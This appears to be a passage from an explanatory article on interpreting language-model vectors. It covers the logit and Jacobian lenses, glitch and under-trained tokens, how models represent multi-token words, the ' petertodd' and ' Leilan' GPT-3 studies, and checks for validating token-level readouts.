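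A newer method, which Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues (2026) call the Jacobian lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, measures a vector's effects instead of what it resembles. According to Bownds (2026), in *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace*, the lens finds the concepts that a model's activations are "poised to verbalize" by measuring each activation's effect on later outputs, averaged over many contexts.

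Changing a vector slightly and watching the model's output can give a different answer from the logit lens. Suppose the remaining layers swap the two numbers in a vector. The logit lens decodes (1, 2) as " bones", but the model turns it into (2, 1) and outputs " apples". Slight changes to the vector would reveal the swap.

Such a method could still list unused tokens if it ranks tokens by logit. A change in the vector can shift an unused token's logit a great deal while its probability stays close to zero, so a ranking by probability would rarely include it.

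Even a perfect readout in words would describe only part of a model. The paper compares the representations it finds to a *global workspace*, a proposed part of the brain's processing that people can report on and use to reason deliberately, while most other processing stays automatic.

### Neighbours, weights and inputs

A simpler method describes a vector by listing the tokens whose embeddings are closest to it. In GPT-J, the glitch tokens near the centroid appear on almost every list because they are unusually close to all other tokens.

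Subtracting the centroid from every embedding removes this advantage. But it leaves a glitch token such as " SolidGoldMagikarp" with a very short vector. If that vector's direction is random, the token's neighbours will be arbitrary.

Researchers also compare a model's weights with its vocabulary. In *Patterns and Messages*, McCormick (2025) applies layer normalization to the vocabulary, then looks for the tokens that match each weight vector. McCormick limits the method to behaviour related to word meanings, since much of what the layers add must be other kinds of information. The same comparison can label *learned features*, which are directions that a second network extracts from a model's activations.

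Normalization prevents a token from scoring highly just because its embedding is long. But it adds another source of error because it can make a row that weight decay has shrunk almost to nothing as long as any other, with whatever direction the row has left.

If the under-trained rows point in random directions, they do little harm. Suppose they make up 1% of the vocabulary and a weight vector has no connection with word meanings, so the list of its ten best-matching tokens is accidental. About one such list in ten would contain an under-trained token.

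Glitch tokens cause more trouble if they all lie in the same direction from the centroid, as an illustrative calculation for GPT2-xl shows. Its farthest glitch tokens are about 3.3 from the centroid, while the average for all tokens is 1.84. Assume that these glitch tokens share a direction and that ordinary tokens are scattered at random. For a randomly chosen feature, the best of 50,000 ordinary tokens scores about 4.2 standard deviations above the centroid. The glitch tokens are 1.8 times as far out as the average token, so they outscore it whenever their direction scores above 2.3 standard deviations, which happens for about 1% of features. In a study of 10,000 features, glitch tokens would therefore top the token lists of about 100. Real features and tokens are not random, so this is only a rough indication of the risk.

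Searching for inputs that maximize an output, the method that led to the discovery of glitch tokens, can go wrong in two ways. The first, which is documented, is that the same few glitch tokens can be the closest real tokens to many different points in embedding space. The second, which is inferred, is that layers may respond arbitrarily to a token they never processed in training, and the search keeps whichever token raises the target's score most. The winning prompt may then reflect an accident of training and reveal nothing about the concept the researcher had in mind.

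### Words that span several tokens

Even if every token's embedding were perfectly trained, many words would have no embedding of their own. Llama 2's tokenizer splits "northeastern" into " n", "ort", "he" and "astern", and none of these pieces means "north" or "east".

In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) tested whether Llama 2 7B represents words that span several tokens as units. They took 10,000 English words of two to four tokens and made nonsense words by shuffling the tokens, keeping beginnings at the beginning and endings at the end. They classified each item as a word or nonsense by its nearest neighbours among the model's internal vectors. The classifier was right 89% of the time in the best layer when it used the vector at the last token, but only 61% of the time when it used the vector at the second-last token. The last token's vector thus seems to reflect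 that a word is complete, not just that its first pieces often occur together.

In further experiments, the researchers tried to recover a word from the vector at its last token. For words that have their own token, they split the word artificially or added a typing error, then checked whether the input embedding closest to the vector was that of the original word. Words without their own token have no input embedding to compare with, so the researchers inserted the vector into a new prompt that asked the model to repeat the word.

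| Text given to the model | Words recovered in the best layer | Words recovered in at least one layer |
|---|---|---|
| Single-token words split into 2–5 pieces | over 80% | 93.2% |
| Single-token words with a typing error | about 40% | 66% |
| Words that always take several tokens | 64% | 77.4% |

These results are good evidence for token readouts as well as for whole-word representations. Llama 2 has 32,000 tokens, so an arbitrary readout would almost never produce the right word. For artificially split words, the recovery rate peaked around the fifteenth layer and then fell, possibly because the model had shifted to predicting the next token. A readout from a single layer can therefore miss a word that could be recovered a few layers earlier.

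Kaplan and colleagues never recovered 22.6% of multi-token words, which they take as a hint that the model doesn't store those words as units. That is possible, but the test also requires the model to read an unfamiliar vector and write the word. Glitch tokens show that a model can fail to repeat a token while still having information about it.

Attention and the feed-forward networks seem to play different roles in combining tokens into words. In two-token words, the second token attended strongly to the first in the first two or three layers, and up to 90% less in later layers. For 70% of the misspelled words, the feed-forward networks added a vector close to the whole word's embedding, usually before the word could be read from the hidden state.

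The researchers also used these vectors to add new words to the vocabulary. They mapped each word's internal vector to an input and an output embedding, briefly trained two correction matrices, and left the rest of the model unchanged. For comparison, they made other new embeddings by averaging those of a word's pieces. The table shows how often the model's top choice for the next token was right.

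| Text | Original vocabulary | New rows from internal vectors | New rows from averaged pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| English Wikipedia | 52.2% | 51.9% | 47.3% |
| Biomedical abstracts | 51.7% | 51.1% | 47.9% |
| Arabic Wikipedia | 53.5% | 53.2% | 21.1% |

Averaging worked especially badly in Arabic. A word's meaning is evidently not just the sum of its tokens' embeddings, so looking up each token's neighbours would not reveal it.

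As the meaning of the whole word builds up, information about its pieces becomes harder to find. In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) trained *linear probes*, simple classifiers that predict a nearby token from one internal vector. They used 428,000 tokens of text and trained a separate probe for each layer of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B and each position from three tokens back to one token ahead.

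They then tested the probes on names in factual statements, such as "Star Wars", and on multi-token words in 500 Wikipedia articles. Over the early layers, the probes quickly lost the ability to identify the current and preceding tokens at the last token of a name or word, but not at other positions. At "Wars", for example, the vector may come to represent the film series instead of the separate words "Star" and "Wars".

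Given the injectivity result of Nikolaou and colleagues, "erased" information must still be there, but in a form that a linear probe can't read. A readout that no longer shows a token is therefore weak evidence that the model has lost it.

Feucht and colleagues turned the effect into a score for finding a model's hidden vocabulary. For a sequence of *n* tokens, it is

score = (*D*_last + *D*_inside − *D*_before) / (1 + 2*n*)

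Each *D* measures the drop, from layer 1 to layer 9, in the probability that the probes give to the correct token. *D*_last is the drop for the last token at its own position. The other two terms use the drops for the tokens one and two places before each position in the sequence. *D*_inside sums the drops for tokens that belong to the sequence, and *D*_before sums those for tokens that come before it.

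As an invented example, suppose the sequence is "dram" and "atic", and at the last position the probability for "atic" drops by 0.7 and the probability for "dram" drops by 0.8. If the drops for the tokens before the word add up to 0.2, the score is (0.7 + 0.8 − 0.2)/5 = 0.26. In a real passage about the pianist Thelonious Monk, "dramatic" got one of the highest scores and ", and fast whole" got one of the lowest.

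The method doesn't produce anything close to a complete dictionary. It recovered about 1,800 sequences from the Wikipedia articles for Llama 2 and about 900 for Llama 3. Multi-token words or names made up 44.9% of the Llama 2 sequences but only 5% of the Llama 3 sequences. The method found fewer than 2% of the multi-token words in the text for Llama 2 and about 0.1% for Llama 3. Some of the other sequences, such as "gold medalists" or "thank you for your understanding", may be real units, but there is no list of what a model treats as a unit to check them against. Both models belong to the same family, so other models might behave differently.

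### " petertodd" and " Leilan"

The token " petertodd" comes from a Bitcoin developer's username, and the token " Leilan" comes from the game Puzzle & Dragons. In *The ' petertodd' phenomenon*, Watkins (2023) collected thousands of replies from GPT-3 models to prompts about the two tokens, typically 250 per prompt. Watkins stressed that the findings concern a token and not any person.

The investigation began when Watkins added "immediately!" to a request to repeat " petertodd", and davinci-instruct-beta spelled out "NOTHING IS FAIR IN THIS WORLD OF MADNESS!" in capital letters with hyphens. The same wording produced nothing noteworthy for the other glitch tokens.

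Many later replies from davinci-instruct-beta and its base model, davinci, were about tyrants, demons, death and entropy. To measure the pattern, Watkins asked davinci-instruct-beta which character from a given setting is most closely related to " petertodd".

| Setting | Most frequent answers out of 250 |
|---|---|
| Doctor Who | The Master (151), The Doctor (55) |
| Harry Potter | Voldemort (89), Albus Dumbledore (25) |
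| The Bible | Satan (75), Judas Iscariot (22) |
| Greek mythology | Prometheus (60), Hades (13) |
| Hindu deities | Shiva (58), Vishnu (48), Brahma (41) |
| The Simpsons | Mr Burns (47), Ned Flanders (28), Nelson Muntz (28) |

The preference for villains is clear in some settings and weak in others. In the Bible question, Satan, the Devil, Lucifer and the Antichrist make up 45% of the answers. The post reports no counts for an ordinary name in the same questions, so we can't tell from the table how much of the preference comes from the token. A model might often choose Voldemort or Satan for any unfamiliar name because those two are famous.

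Another model, text-davinci-003, gave quite different answers: the biblical priest Melchizedek and the android Data from Star Trek. When Watkins asked it for poems about " petertodd" 2,000 times, 1,042 of the poems mentioned " Leilan" and only 12 (0.6%) mentioned " petertodd". Putting quotation marks around the token changed the results considerably.

Watkins also noticed that text-davinci-003 connected " petertodd" with artificial intelligence, and this time he reported controls. They were "petertogg", an invented name, and " gmaxwell", a glitch token from the username of another Bitcoin developer. The table shows the share of replies that mentioned AI.

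| Request | " petertodd" | "petertogg" | " gmaxwell" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say something reassuring about it | about 15% | 0% | 0% |
| Cross it with language | about 35% | about 4% | 6% |
| Let it steer human civilization | almost 60% | about 4% | about 4% |

Wording alone can't explain these differences, because only the name changed. They are too large to be chance, and the low figures for " gmaxwell" show that not every glitch token has this effect. But Watkins used only two controls, and he chose the questions after seeing earlier replies about AI. The link to AI also isn't unique to " petertodd". When he asked the same model what kind of technology it associated with " Leilan", 62% of the replies mentioned AI, although asking about technology makes that answer more likely.

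Watkins prompted three models 500 times each with "Leilan is the archetype of" and counted the themes in their replies. The most consistent theme for " Leilan" was a goddess.

| Theme | text-davinci-003 | davinci-instruct-beta | davinci |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goddess | 93% | 67% | 43% |
| Motherhood | 66% | 58% | 32% |
| Fertility | 87% | 16% | 8% |
| Mesopotamia | 87% | 1% | 6% |
| The Moon | 8% | 10% | 3% |

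The word "archetype" makes a mythological answer more likely, and the table has no comparison with another female name. The prompt also affects the details. In poems, both instruction-trained models commonly portrayed " Leilan" as a moon goddess, but few of the replies counted here mention the Moon.

Some of these associations probably come from the training text. In the game, Leilan is a dragon-like deity who fights alongside other gods, and in two pieces of fan fiction she battles Satan. Tell Leilan is also an archaeological site in Syria, in a region where people once worshipped the goddess Ishtar. A few such passages could lead a model to associate a rare token with goddesses, war and Mesopotamia. Similarly, many replies about " petertodd" mentioned cryptocurrency. When a reader searched for prompts that make GPT-2 continue with " petertodd", the continuations were about Bitcoin.

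The training text explains the villains less well. The embedding of " petertodd" may have ended up close to words such as "antagonist" by accident, much as janus suggested for the words that replaced " SolidGoldMagikarp". Another reader proposed that it might resemble the difference between "antagonist" and "protagonist", a direction that no single word names. Inserting such vectors into a model would test both ideas, but OpenAI never released GPT-3's embeddings and retired the models in January 2024. Watkins found only harmless words near " petertodd" in GPT-J, but the token could have different neighbors in GPT-3.

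The most dramatic replies also depended on selection. In one case, Watkins began a sentence comparing " petertodd" to an astronomical object and got an odd reply about a "self-modifying loop". He put this line into the next prompt, and the model then produced some of the most malevolent text in the collection. The evidence for a link with entropy is a list of striking examples from different prompts, with no count of how often the theme appeared. The files of 250 unselected replies are much better evidence.

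After a change in February 2023, ChatGPT wrote cheerful verse about the Bitcoin developer. Watkins thinks this was most likely because the tokenizer now split the name into " pet", "erto" and "dd", which the model could connect with "Peter" and "Todd". If so, the strange associations belonged to the single token rather than to the name. But OpenAI may have changed the model at the same time.

*Exploring the petertodd / Leilan duality in GPT-2 and GPT-J* (Watkins, 2024) tried similar prompts on older open models and asked three chatbots to summarize the replies. For GPT2-small, Claude Opus described " petertodd" as a ruler and " Leilan" as a supportive figure, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet linked " Leilan" with kings and established power, and " petertodd" with disruption. The prompts called both tokens archetypes, and one asked what each token represents, which invites a contrast. Prompts that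 asked only for lists of associated words produced more negative terms and more references to Bitcoin.

The counts therefore support only the claim that " petertodd" moved the replies of particular GPT-3 models towards certain themes. They do not show that GPT-3 contained a universal villain or was describing itself.

### Checking a token-level claim

Under-trained tokens are a manageable problem for most readouts, since the severe cases usually make up only 0.1% to 1% of a vocabulary. A researcher can remove unreachable tokens and the rows with the most suspicious embedding scores, then list the vector's top tokens again. If the description of the vector changes completely, it depended on those rows. Subtracting the centroid can't replace this check, because it leaves a ranking by dot product unchanged.

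The next step is to apply the same method to random vectors, because a neat list can arise by chance. For one of Marks's random directions in GPT-2-large, the closest tokens were mostly related verbs. The random vectors should have the same average and spread as the model's real ones, because vectors scattered around zero would lack any offset the real ones share. It also helps if the person who labels the lists doesn't know which are random. Claims based on replies, such as those about " petertodd", can be checked in a similar way by choosing the questions in advance and asking the model the same questions with many other names, both ordinary words and glitch tokens.

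A third test is to change the tokenization while keeping the text. If a readout describes the word "cats", it should also appear in the middle layers at "ts" when the model receives "ca" and "ts". If it disappears, it may describe only the row for the single token. One failure is not conclusive, since Kaplan and colleagues could not recover 7% of artificially split words in any layer.

The strongest test is to change the vector and see whether the model's behaviour changes as the label predicts. Kaplan and colleagues did this with questions about capital cities. They split each country's name into two tokens and used the logit lens to find the network outputs that seemed to contain the name. These outputs were in about 5% of the layers. They then removed either these outputs or the same number of randomly chosen ones.

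| Condition | Correct capitals |
|---|---|
| Country name as one token | 95% |
| Country name split in two | 88% |
| Split, with random outputs removed | 74% |
| Split, with outputs labelled as the country removed | 41% |

The random control shows that 14 points of the 47-point fall, from 88% to 41%, could come from removing any outputs at all rather than from losing the country's name. The remaining 33 points are good evidence that the labelled outputs matter for identifying the country, although those outputs may also contain information that the label doesn't mention. A stricter test would be to replace them with the outputs for another country. If the label is right, the model should then name that country's capital.
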